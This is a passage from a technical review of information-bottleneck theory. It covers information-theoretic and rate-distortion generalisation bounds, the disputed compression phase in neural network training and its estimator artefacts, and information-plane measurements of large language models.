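The combined measure did best on both counts, as the theorem suggests, but for ranking the networks it was hardly better than the average superfluous information alone. These figures all depend on how the researchers estimated the information. They added artificial noise to the representations and approximated the distribution of trained weights with Gaussians. The experiments test whether the main terms vary with the generalisation gap, but not whether the full bound is small enough to be useful.

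### What the weights keep about the training set

A simpler bound uses I(S;W) alone and does not mention a representation. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that

|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W) / n)

with I(S;W) in nats. The number σ limits how widely the loss varies between examples, and a loss between 0 and 1 has a σ of at most 1/2.

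The proof compares two situations. If the weights were independent of S, their average loss on S would on average equal their loss on new data. In reality they depend on S, and the KL divergence between the real joint distribution of S and W and the independent one is I(S;W). A standard inequality then gives, for any positive λ,

λ × (expected gap) ≤ I(S;W) + λ²σ² / (2n)

Choosing the best λ gives the theorem.

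With 50,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees an expected gap of at most 0.1 only if the weights hold no more than 1,000 nats about the training set, or about 0.03 bits per example. At one bit per example, the bound is 0.59. This guarantee applies to the average over possible training sets. The corresponding high-probability theorem requires about four million examples to guarantee a 95% chance that the gap is within 0.1, with I(S;W) still at 1,000 nats.

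Xu and Raginsky also consider choosing the weights to minimise the average training loss plus I(S;W)/β. This is a rate–distortion problem in which the training set is the signal, the weights are its representation and the training loss is the distortion. The optimal rule has the exponential form derived earlier, with p(w|s) proportional to p(w) exp(−β × training loss). Since p(w) depends on the unknown data distribution, they replace it with a fixed distribution, which gives the Gibbs algorithm.

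The bound is vacuous when training is deterministic and the weights are continuous, because I(S;W) is then infinite. This happens even when W is just the average of n Gaussian measurements, which is unlikely to overfit.

### Lossy compression of the learned model

Sefidgaran, Gohari and colleagues (2022), in *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Learning Algorithms*, avoid this problem by allowing the weights to be slightly wrong. They replace W with a coarser version Ŵ and define the distortion as the difference between the generalisation gaps of the two. R(ε) is the lowest I(S;Ŵ) for which the average distortion is at most ε in size. Applying the previous bound to Ŵ and adding back the distortion gives

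|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² R(ε) / n) + ε

When ε is zero, Ŵ can equal W, which recovers the result of Xu and Raginsky. Ŵ exists only in the proof, so nobody has to find it or use it in place of the trained model.

Suppose moving the weights by a distance r changes the loss on any example by at most Lr. Then R(ε) is no larger than the ordinary rate–distortion function of W at a distortion of ε/(2L), with distance as the distortion measure. If the weights can take only finitely many values and their distribution is known, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute this bound.

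The average W of n Gaussian measurements shows the benefit. If each measurement has mean 0 and variance 1, W is typically within about 1/√n of zero. Always using Ŵ = 0 takes no bits and gives a bound of at most 2L/√n, which is 0.02 for L = 1 and 10,000 measurements. Sefidgaran and colleagues use squared distance in the same example and get a bound that shrinks as 1/n. But only a constant loss can satisfy their condition, which limits how much the loss can change over a given squared distance. Splitting a move into k equal steps divides the limit on the total change by k, and k can be arbitrarily large, so the loss can't change at all.

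The number of weights also matters less than how they vary. As ε shrinks, the rate grows like a dimension multiplied by log(1/ε), and this dimension can be far below the number of weights if training always leads to a small part of the weight space. For large n, Sefidgaran and colleagues bound the gap by √(4σ² × dimension × ln(nL²) / n). With 50,000 examples, σ = 1/2 and L = 1, the bound is 0.15 for 100 dimensions and 15 for a million. They also prove a high-probability version in which the confidence term grows with ln(1/δ) instead of 1/δ. This version requires the algorithm to be compressible under every joint distribution of S and W close to the real one.

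The same approach works for representations. In *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025) object that bounds based on I(X;T), including the one by Kawaguchi and colleagues, are vacuous for deterministic encoders of continuous inputs, because the mutual information is usually infinite. Kawaguchi and colleagues had anticipated this by rounding T into bins, which makes the bound finite but not necessarily small, and adding a penalty for the resulting change in the loss. Finer bins raise the information term and lower the penalty.

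Sefidgaran and colleagues instead count the bits needed to describe the representations of both the training set and an equally large set of new examples. The code may use the labels, but it must treat training and new examples with the same label alike. If the encoder also treats them alike, the description can be short. The memorising encoder treats them differently, since it outputs 1 for training inputs with label 1 and 0 for new inputs with that label. Specifying which of these inputs get a 1 takes about n bits. The main term of the bound is the description length divided by n, so for this encoder it stays near 1 however large n is.

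When the training error is close to zero, the gap itself shrinks in proportion to the description length divided by n, and otherwise in proportion to its square root. Sefidgaran and colleagues also turned the description length into a training penalty, which outperformed the variational bottleneck on four image datasets. *Multiview Representation Learning via Distributed Joint Latent Space Structuring* (2025) adds a lossy version for C classes:

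expected gap ≤ √((2 × description length + C + 2) / n) + ε

This bound uses the description length of a coarser encoder whose generalisation gap differs from the original encoder's by at most ε on average, so it can stay finite when the original encoder is deterministic.

### Description length and the 2026 analysis

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, connect the bottleneck to the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. For weights stored at finite precision, they derive

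I(encoder;S) ≤ H(encoder) ≤ H(W) ≤ average code length of W

If a network's weights have a short code, the term that Kawaguchi and colleagues added for learned encoders is therefore small. The reverse need not hold, since randomness in training can produce weights that take many bits to write down but contain little information about S. The chain is also very loose for ordinary networks. A million uncompressed 16-bit weights take 16 million bits, while the earlier guarantee of a 0.1 gap from 50,000 examples allowed only 1,443 bits.

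Instead of coding the weights directly, Yang and colleagues use a prequential code, which transmits the training labels in blocks to a receiver who already has the inputs:

1. Send the first block using equal probabilities for all labels.
2. Train the network on the labels sent so far, and use its predictions to encode the next block. The receiver can repeat the same training, so nobody has to send any weights.
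3. Continue to the end, then subtract the final network's total cross-entropy loss on the training labels.

The result is the prequential regret. If 50,000 labels are random choices among ten classes, earlier labels do not help predict later ones, and the code takes about 166,000 bits. If the final network has memorised all the labels, nearly all of those bits are regret. The regret is much smaller if the labels follow a simple rule that the network learns from the first few blocks.

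Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least as large as the information that the weights contain about the training labels, given the inputs. The proof requires the trained network to give the training labels at least as much probability as would an observer who knew only the inputs, the final weights and the training procedure. They expect this condition to hold for networks that fit nearly all their training labels, unless the weights almost uniquely identify those labels, but they cannot check it directly for real networks.

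They then use the regret to bound the error on a finite test set, but the bounds as stated don't rule out any test error. The proof also has to encode which examples were in the training set. With 50,000 training and 50,000 test examples, there are about 2^99,991 possible splits. The bound excludes only outcomes whose probability under a random split is less than 1 divided by the number of splits. If a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong, the probability that a random split would put all the errors in the test set is exactly that threshold, so even a test error of 100% satisfies the bound. The version for random training has the same problem.

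The evidence that the regret predicts the generalisation gap therefore comes from experiments. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same range of settings as Kawaguchi and colleagues. The regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the gap in loss and a Spearman correlation of 0.88, slightly better than the best combined measure in the table above. For the gap in classification error, the Pearson correlation was also 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the combined measure. Correlations were similarly strong for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Three of those networks had negative regret, which cannot be a description length, but all three had fitted less than 25% of their training labels and so fell outside the theory's conditions. Yang and colleagues did not test transformers or language models.

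These correlations are weaker evidence for compression than they look. The prequential code encodes each block of labels before the network trains on it, so the code length is a sum of losses on unseen examples. Subtracting the final training loss gives the regret, which is close to the generalisation gap averaged over earlier stages of training. For this reason alone, the regret could predict the final gap well, whether or not a short description makes a network generalise.

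## Whether trained networks discard input information

Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that a network generalises because its layers discard information about the input. For this to explain ordinary networks, training that minimises only the loss on the labels must also lower the rate I(X;T). Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that the rate does fall, and that it falls for most of training. Later researchers have challenged both their measurements and their conclusion.

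The disagreement is about hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. A classifier's final label always discards nearly all information about the input.

### The two-phase claim

According to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, training has two phases. In a short fitting phase, the layers gain information about the label, so I(T;Y) rises. In a much longer compression phase, they lose information about the input, so I(X;T) falls, while I(T;Y) mostly keeps rising given enough training data. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep networks.

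Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the change to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. At first, different batches produce similar updates, and the weights move steadily in a direction that reduces the error. After about 350 epochs (passes through the training data), the error is small and the updates are mostly noise. The weights then move at random, constrained only to keep the training error low. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this random movement maximises the uncertainty about the input given the representation, H(X|T), and therefore minimises I(X;T). Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, objects that they gave no derivation for this step.

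They also used compression to explain why deep networks train faster. In simple diffusion, the time needed grows exponentially with the information lost. Losing 6 nats in one layer would take time proportional to exp(6), or about 403, while losing 2 nats in each of three layers would take 3 × exp(2), or about 22.

Their evidence came from small networks with up to seven fully connected layers, of widths 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Each neuron applied the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. The input was 12 binary digits, giving 4,096 equally likely patterns and an entropy of 12 bits. A symmetric rule sorted the patterns into 64 groups and assigned nearly deterministic binary labels, so I(X;Y) was about 0.99 bits. Since the group is a sufficient statistic for the label and takes at most 6 bits to specify, an ideal representation could discard at least half of the input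 information.

To estimate the information in a layer, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each neuron's output with the bin it fell in. They then calculated I(X;T) and I(T;Y) over all 4,096 patterns, including those the network had not trained on. They repeated this for 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples.

In networks trained on 85% of the patterns, estimates of I(T;Y) rose within a few hundred epochs, and those of I(X;T) then fell over thousands more. The 50 networks followed similar paths, and their layers ended close to the information curve. But in networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, compression also removed a significant amount of information about the label, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the resulting overfitting largely to compression. Even in the original experiments, compression could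 accompany good or bad generalisation, depending on the amount of data.

### Why the true information does not fall

An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so each input produces exactly one value of T. H(T|X) is therefore zero, and I(X;T) equals H(T), which is usually infinite if the input is continuous. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) cites a proof of this by Amjad and Geiger that covers tanh and many other common activation functions.

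If the input is instead drawn from a finite dataset of n different examples, almost every choice of weights gives each example its own value of T, so I(X;T) is log₂ n bits throughout training. For the 4,096 patterns, this is 12 bits in every layer. Even a layer of two neurons can keep all 12 bits, because real numbers have unlimited precision. When mutual information is computed exactly, every layer therefore stays at the same point in the information plane, with 12 bits about X and 0.99 bits about Y.

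The estimates therefore fell because of the binning. Suppose a tanh neuron receives 0.5 for one input and 1 for another. Its outputs are 0.46 and 0.76, which fall in different bins. If training makes the weights five times larger, the neuron receives 2.5 and 5, and its outputs are 0.987 and 0.9999. Both now fall in the top bin, so the estimate does not distinguish the two inputs, although a later layer could still distinguish them. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the weights in their networks grew significantly during training.

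The binned estimates can also violate the data processing inequality, under which information about the input cannot increase from one layer to the next. Geiger describes an experiment by Schiemer and Ye in which a two-neuron layer had a lower estimate throughout training than the 12-neuron layer after it. The wider layer had more combinations of bins in which to separate the inputs. In large layers, this effect can hide any change. When Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) used only two bins per neuron in a convolutional network, the estimates for all layers stayed near the maximum, log₂ n.

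A binned estimate measures how spread out the representations are relative to the bin size. This may still be a useful property, but the theorems about I(X;T) do not apply to it directly.

### Other activation functions and training methods

In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) tested three of the theory's claims: that training has two phases, that compression causes good generalisation, and that the randomness of gradient descent causes compression. They concluded that none holds in general.

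Their best-known experiment replaced tanh with ReLU, a function that outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The ReLU network performed about as well on the synthetic task, but its hidden layers did not compress. Geiger notes that three methods of estimating information gave the same result. The numerical example above shows why the activation function matters. A ReLU neuron that receives 2.5 and 5 outputs them unchanged, so larger weights push the two outputs further apart instead of into the same bin.

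Saxe and colleagues also trained two deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. One generalised well and the other overfitted, but neither compressed. A tanh network compressed but overfitted badly. By these estimates, compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

Saxe and colleagues computed each update from the whole training set to remove the noise from random batches. Compression still occurred, so this noise cannot be its only cause.

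Another of their experiments gives the theory some support. When only part of the input was relevant to the task, the hidden layers did compress the irrelevant part, even though the total information about the input could keep rising. This compression happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a later phase. A network may therefore filter its input without any fall in I(X;T).

These experiments are strong evidence against a universal claim, since one clear exception is enough to refute it. They don't establish how much information the ReLU networks kept, because their estimates have the same problem as the original ones.

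Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv continued to develop the theory. In tutorial slides from September 2018, Tishby (2018) still presented random training dynamics as "The mechanism of representation compression in Deep Learning". Shwartz-Ziv's dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, includes a 2019 manuscript with Painsky and Tishby on compression and generalisation, and a 2020 paper with Alemi on infinite collections of infinitely wide networks. Each of these networks has different random starting weights, so an input does not determine the representation, and the information between them is finite. According to Geiger, Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi found no compression, and overfitting coincided with a rise in I(X;T) and a fall in I(T;Y). The rise in I(X;T) fits the idea that overfitted networks keep too much information about the input, but these networks generalised without a compression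 phase.

Networks designed to be invertible also provide evidence against the need for compression, because their hidden layers keep all the information about the input. Alomrani notes that such networks had reached state-of-the-art accuracy on standard benchmarks by 2021.

### Noise and clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) made I(X;T) finite by adding Gaussian noise to the output of every neuron. They also developed a way to estimate I(X;T) in these noisy networks and tracked its value during training. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy report in their tutorial that the noisy networks generalised as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better.

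I(X;T) did fall in some of these networks, so compression can be real when the network itself contains noise. It fell because the representations of inputs with the same label moved closer together. The noise blurs each representation, and I(X;T) depends on how many remain distinguishable. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, I(X;T) is close to 12 bits if their representations are all far apart, and close to 1 bit if they collapse into two tight, equally common clusters, one for each label.

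Goldfeld and colleagues also found the same clustering in deterministic networks. The true I(X;T) cannot fall in those networks, but the binned estimate does, because clustered representations share bins. The compression phase can therefore be explained geometrically, as training often moves the representations of inputs that the network must treat alike closer together.

Clustering does not support the claim about generalisation, however. Geiger points out that one of the noisy networks reached top accuracy without clustering. The estimated information could also rise and fall several times during training instead of following two phases. In a noisy network, I(X;T) also depends on the amount of noise, which the researcher chooses. Halving the noise raises the information even if the underlying representations do not change.

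### Bins that adapt to each layer

The ReLU result depended partly on how Saxe and colleagues set their bins. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) pointed out in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* that the largest ReLU output can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. If one set of bins covers the whole range, nearly all the outputs of some layers fall into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bins for every layer at every epoch, so that each bin contained the same number of distinct output values.

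They trained networks with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons on the original synthetic task, using 50 sets of starting weights for each activation function. Some ReLU networks compressed and then fitted the labels, some only fitted them, and in others the hidden layers hardly moved in the information plane. On average, the estimates for ReLU barely changed. Three other functions without an upper limit on their output (ELU, Swish and centred softplus) showed compression on average, though less than tanh, so compression does not require an upper limit.

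Penalising large weights made the ReLU networks compress strongly, and their test accuracy kept rising instead of falling from overfitting. The penalty also changes the network in other ways, so compression may not be what prevented overfitting. When Chelombiev and colleagues compared networks directly, accuracy correlated significantly with compression only in the last layer, not in the hidden layers.

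The last layer converts the network's scores into label probabilities. As a classifier becomes more confident, these probabilities approach 0 or 1 and fall into fewer combinations of bins. Geiger therefore finds it plausible that accuracy and compression are linked in this layer. The link may only show that accurate networks were more confident, and it is not evidence that they discarded information in earlier layers.

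The adaptive bins are narrowest where outputs are most common, so two representations the same distance apart can share a bin at one epoch and fall into different bins at another. A fall in the estimate can reflect clustering, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret.

Geiger reviewed 20 studies of the information plane and found that compression was less common than the original paper suggested. The choice of estimator often determined the result. For example, three studies used neural networks to estimate the information in image classifiers. One found compression mainly in the deep layers, starting in the first epoch. Another found it mainly in the early layers, at the end of training. The third found it only when training penalised large weights. Geiger judged the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one.

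### Binary networks

A network whose neurons output only 0 or 1 avoids the problem of infinite information. A layer of ten such neurons has 1,024 possible patterns, so it can hold at most 10 bits, and researchers don't need to choose bins or add noise. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 such networks, with three runs for each of 125 configurations, on the original synthetic task and three standard image datasets.

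Even here, the sample must be large enough. The entropy of 20 independent fair bits is 20 bits, but an estimate from 1,000 examples cannot exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger calculated that the 10,000 test images in each dataset were enough for layers of up to about ten neurons, and the roughly 800 test patterns in the synthetic task for up to about seven. They criticise an earlier study of binary networks for analysing 20-neuron layers, which have about a million possible patterns.

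Compression was common, with I(X;T) ending training at least 25% below its highest value in a large majority of cases. In one network trained on handwritten digits, it fell to slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer was close to producing one pattern per digit. But in the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plotted, I(X;T) was highest in the first epoch, so it did not rise before it fell. In one network trained on photographs, most of the fall came before I(T;Y) began to rise much. Their measure of compression counts any fall from the maximum, so it does not show that compression happened in a separate second phase.

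They also calculated the rank correlation between the final I(X;T) and accuracy. The theory predicts a negative correlation, with less information accompanying higher accuracy. Of 19 correlations, 4 were significantly negative and 12 were significantly positive. The table shows a selection for the last hidden layer:

| Dataset | Layer widths | Correlation between I(X;T) and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
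| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1024–20–20–20–10 | −0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Convolutions, then 120–84–10 | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutions, then 50–50–10 | −0.26 (not significant) |
| Original synthetic task | 10–8–6–4 | +0.55 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 50–10–10 | +0.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1024–20–10–A–10, with A from 2 to 10 | +0.86 |

The highest correlation arises because that layer has only four possible patterns when A is 2. Four patterns cannot distinguish ten kinds of clothing, so low information and low accuracy necessarily go together. The other networks in the table had fixed widths, and the researchers varied the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. Strong weight decay can remove useful information along with irrelevant detail, which would also produce a positive correlation.

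The positive result on the original synthetic task is a particular problem for the theory because the measured layer had only four neurons, well within the range where estimates are reliable. Still, the experiments show only correlations among small networks, and they do not isolate the effect of compression because weight decay affects both information and accuracy. They also provide little evidence about the wide layers of modern networks, whose information nobody can yet estimate reliably from ordinary datasets.

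### Changing the definition of compression

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) keeps the idea of a compression phase but changes the quantity that has to fall during it. The new version uses synergy, the information that several features provide together but not separately. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and Z is 1 only when they differ, neither bit alone gives any information about Z, but together they determine it.

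Let Z be the network's output, N the number of input features, and X⁻ⁱ all the features except Xᵢ. Westphal and colleagues propose that training maximises

I(Z;Y) − (1/(2βN)) Σ [I(X⁻ⁱ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q)]

where Q is a variable that combines the output and the label in a way meant to emphasise correct predictions. If every prediction is correct, Q equals Z. As in the original bottleneck, a larger β weakens the penalty.

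This penalty can change while the rate stays the same. In the two-bit example, suppose predictions are always correct and β is 1. If the output is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, the penalty is zero. If the output copies X₁, the penalty is 0.5 bits, but the output holds 1 bit about the input in both cases. A fall in the generalised penalty therefore shows that the network relies more on combinations of features, not that it has discarded input information.

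On the original synthetic task, the new measure showed compression with all five activation functions tested, including ReLU, while the standard measure showed it only with tanh. The new measure also fell as image networks of 20 to 110 layers trained and as BERT, a transformer language model, learned to classify news headlines. The clearest paths for BERT came when the researchers first trained it on random labels, which is an unusual extra step.

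The estimates are a serious weakness. For the image networks, Westphal and colleagues reduced each picture to 50 features, divided each feature into 30 bins, and used 5,000 examples. X⁻ⁱ still contains 49 features, so nearly every example probably has a unique combination of bins. The estimated I(X⁻ⁱ;Q) then equals the estimated entropy of Q, whatever the true relationship between the features and the output.

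Even under the new definition, the evidence for compression in large networks depends heavily on the estimator. Kernel density estimation, which smooths the data instead of binning it, still showed compression under the new measure for every activation function and, more weakly, in BERT. But it gave no interpretable results for the image networks under either the new or the standard measure. A Gaussian-based estimator gave no interpretable results for the image networks or BERT.

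### Reconstructing each layer's input

A different approach is to measure how well a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each layer, they trained a linear decoder to recover small patches of the input from the output. The score, R², is the fraction of the variance in new patches that the decoder recovers, so 1 means perfect reconstruction.

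In seven of the nine networks, the score for layers that combine neighbouring positions fell from about 1.0 in the first such layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last. Much of this apparent progressive compression comes from the networks' design. The score was lower when a layer had few output channels relative to the number of directions in which its input varied substantially, and a random layer with too few channels would also lose detail.

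To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones while keeping its input the same. They added four networks trained on smaller images, for a total of 13. In ten of them, the trained layers preserved less of their input on average than the random ones. The average difference ranged from −0.103 to +0.039. In three of those ten, the difference was smaller than 0.01, which the researchers regard as too small to distinguish from the effect of the choice of decoder. Training therefore often made a layer's input harder to recover, but usually only slightly, and in some networks made it easier.

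Training also changed the weights in ways whose effects on recovery partly cancelled out. Giving random layers the same proportion of inactive outputs as the trained layers lowered recovery in all 13 networks. Giving random layers the trained weights' singular vectors, which determine the directions a layer responds to, raised recovery in 11 of the 13.

This method works on much larger networks than the binary study could handle, but it doesn't measure I(X;T), because it compares a layer's output with that layer's own input rather than with the original image. A decoder can also fail to recover information that is present in a complicated form. In layers that did narrow their input, more powerful decoders recovered more than the linear one. The researchers examined the networks only after training, so their results cannot show whether recovery rose or fell during training.

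### Imposing a bottleneck

The studies so far mostly observe whether compression arises by itself. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, instead added a narrow layer to a network and compared it with a network without one. Both had 500 recurrent units, whose state depends on past and current inputs, and the connections among these units stayed fixed. The added layer was linear, and gradient descent trained it to produce a representation from which a simple readout could predict the next input.

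The inputs came from systems with three changing variables, such as the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos. Rajpal and Goodman projected these variables into ten dimensions in a random orientation and added noise. They trained the networks on three systems and tested them on new orientations and on three other systems.

The network without the added layer fitted its training data but failed on both tests, while the network with the layer succeeded. The layer worked best at a width of ten, the same as the input, even though three variables had generated the data. Widening it further increased the error only slightly. The learned representation still had about three effective dimensions, so the network did not need a layer of width three to learn the simple structure.

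The comparison does not isolate compression, because removing the layer also removes the part of the network that gradient descent trains. The improvement could come from that training as well as from the layer's narrowness. The small penalty for widths above ten suggests that narrowness alone may not matter much.

Rajpal and Goodman also used a formula for Gaussian variables to track the standard bottleneck objective with β = 1, which rose early in training and then fell as the network began to generalise. But the representation they measured is an exact linear function of the recurrent units, so the true information between the two is infinite and the Gaussian formula involves dividing by zero. Any finite value must come from rounding or smoothing in the calculation, which makes the curve weak evidence of a compression phase. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether a network could generalise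 to new systems without a compressed representation.

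## Language models measured as lossy compressors

Most of the networks in the dispute over the compression phase were small classifiers. A large language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from trillions of tokens of text, and it often sees each passage only once. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed such models through the information plane during training in *Learning is Forgetting*. They report that the larger models first gain information about the output and then lose information about the input, and they conclude that language models learn "an optimal compression" of their training data.

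Researchers use "compression" to mean several things. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) shows that predicting text well is equivalent to storing it in few bits. A model whose loss is within δ bits of the minimum gives a code whose average length is within δ + 2 bits of that minimum. Conklin's essay *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, which accompanies the 2026 paper, describes training as squeezing trillions of tokens into billions of weights. That description refers to the information the weights keep about the training set, I(S;W). The paper instead measures the rate I(X;T), where T is the model's activations, the vectors of numbers its layers compute at each position in a text.

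X is the text up to and including the current token, and Y is the text that follows. Y covers more than the next token because training also adjusts earlier activations to reduce errors in later predictions. In the essay, Conklin describes later training on human preferences as changing Y from the text that follows to the responses people prefer.

### The soft-entropy estimator

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby put each neuron's output into bins, which takes too much memory for a model with thousands of neurons in each of dozens of layers. Conklin and colleagues used a cheaper method from Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). For each layer, it works as follows:

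1. Scale every activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Draw 100 random directions and calculate the cosine similarity between each one and the activation.
3. Convert the similarities into 100 probabilities that sum to 1, with the closest directions getting the most.
4. Average these probabilities over all positions in the sample and calculate the entropy of the result.
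5. Do the same for each group of positions that share a label, such as the same current token, and subtract the weighted average of the group entropies.

The result is an estimate of the mutual information between the label and the activations. Conklin and colleagues divide it by log 100, the highest possible entropy, and average it over layers.

For example, suppose there are two directions instead of 100 and two equally common tokens. If activations for one token split 90:10 between the directions and those for the other split 10:90, the overall split is 50:50. The overall split has an entropy of 1 bit and each token's split has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the estimate is 0.531 bits. If training moves the two groups closer together, so that they split 60:40 and 40:60, the estimate falls to 0.029 bits, even if later layers can still distinguish them.

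In effect, the method replaces each activation with one direction, chosen at random using the probabilities from step 3, and measures how much information that choice gives about the label. The estimate is finite for a deterministic network, but it can't exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Among the open models tested, the highest estimate for the current token at the end of training was 0.15 of the maximum, or about 1 bit. As with binning, a fall in the estimate shows that activations have moved closer together, but it doesn't show that the model has lost information about the input.

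There are too many possible contexts to use each one as a label, so Conklin and colleagues labelled X by its last one to four tokens, and Y by the same number of following tokens. Their main sample was 10,000 passages of up to 512 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text.

### Two phases in larger models

The training results come mainly from OLMo2, a family of models whose developers publish checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). In the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, both information estimates rose early in training. I(X;T) then fell, and the models slowly approached the line where I(T;Y) = I(X;T). For the 7-billion-parameter model, this change came as the prediction loss began to level off, as Tishby's theory would suggest. The 1-billion-parameter model showed the same early rise but then oscillated and drifted away from the line.

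The pattern in the 7-billion-parameter model also appeared with 50 directions instead of 100, and with two other sets of text. With single-token labels, information about the input fell while information about the output held steady, but with labels of three or four tokens, both fell. Conklin and colleagues suggest that long stretches of preceding and following text are so alike that a model cannot compress one without the other. Still, the original theory predicts that compression removes irrelevant information about the input while keeping information about the output.

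Size alone does not determine whether a model compresses. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, behaved much like the smallest OLMo2 model. In the Pythia family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model went through both phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the 4 trillion used for the smallest OLMo2 model. Conklin and colleagues infer that the larger Pythia model needed more training and that the smaller one had less data to compress. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and testing it would require varying model size and data separately.

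### Whether the compression is optimal

Conklin and colleagues call the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T) "optimality" and regard a model as optimally compressed when the ratio approaches 1. The line where it equals 1 is the bound set by the data processing inequality, which is generally looser than the true information curve, as they acknowledge in a footnote. In the earlier four-symbol example, the best encoders have ratios between 0.53 and 0.64, so an optimal encoder can be far from the line. The true curve touches the line only where some feature of the context can be recovered exactly from the text that follows. Some trivial codes also reach a ratio of 1.

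The true curve for natural language is too hard to compute. Conklin and colleagues ran the iterative bottleneck algorithm on single-token labels for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, using 300,000 sentences. It converged to the point where T holds all of I(X;Y), which they put at 0.7 of the maximum. They assumed the curve follows the line up to that point. But the point where a curve levels off does not determine its path from the origin, so a model close to the line may not be close to optimal.

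The short labels can also violate an assumption of the data processing inequality, which requires T to depend on Y only through X. This holds if X is the whole context, but not if X is only the current token. Suppose a text consists of short passages of the form A B A, with A and B chosen independently. At B, an activation that encodes only the coming A gives full information about the next token and none about the current one, so the ratio can exceed 1 even with perfect estimates. Some of the four-token estimates did exceed 1, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to noise from rare sequences.

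Rare sequences also push the ratio towards 1. If every four-token sequence in the sample occurred only once, each label would correspond to a single activation, whether the label came from the preceding or the following text. The two estimates would be identical, even for an untrained network. Conklin and colleagues found that models lay closer to the line with longer labels, and this effect could be part of the reason. The labels stay the same during training, so this effect alone would not explain why a model approaches the line as it trains.

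The measurements also omit most of the context. A model can draw on hundreds of earlier tokens, but the longest labels contain four. Averaging over layers hides differences between them. Suppose one layer scored 0.20 for the current token and 0.10 for the next, while another scored the reverse. Their average would lie on the line, although neither layer would.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the data processing inequality more narrowly, to set an upper bound on how well a model can perform. This does not require any claim about what the model has discarded.

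### The link with benchmark performance

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 open models from six families on six benchmarks, covering expert knowledge, reasoning, competition mathematics and following instructions. They calculated rank correlations with the models' overall performance, using single-token labels for the first three quantities:

| Estimated quantity | Correlation with performance |
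|---|---|
| Information about the input, I(X;T) | −0.38 |
| Information about the output, I(T;Y) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T) | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

The first three estimates used web text, not the benchmark questions, so the ratio measures a property that generalizes to other tasks. However, the ratio did not predict performance on the instruction-following benchmark, where the correlation was 0.07.

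The ratio may reflect how well a model uses context rather than how close its compression is to optimal. A model that draws on earlier tokens can predict the next token better while devoting less of its activations to the current one, which raises the ratio. This explanation fits the other results, in which better models devoted a smaller share of their estimated information to the current token and a larger share to the two-, three- and four-token context around it.

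The strongest correlation, 0.76, involves a different target. Conklin and colleagues used 10,000 examples from Tulu, a dataset in which each prompt has one response that raters preferred and one they rejected, to estimate how much information the activations contained about whether the model was reading a preferred or rejected response. The researchers note that preferred responses are often more correct or more relevant, so a model that recognises good answers would score well on both this measure and the benchmarks. The result shows that the kind of information a model keeps matters, but it is not evidence that keeping less information helps.

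All of these results are correlations, and the 47 models are not fully independent because models from the same family share much of their design and training data. Conklin and colleagues also controlled for the number of parameters, but this does not account for differences in the quality of training data. They suggest using the ratio to choose checkpoints or decide when to stop training, but have not yet tested either use.

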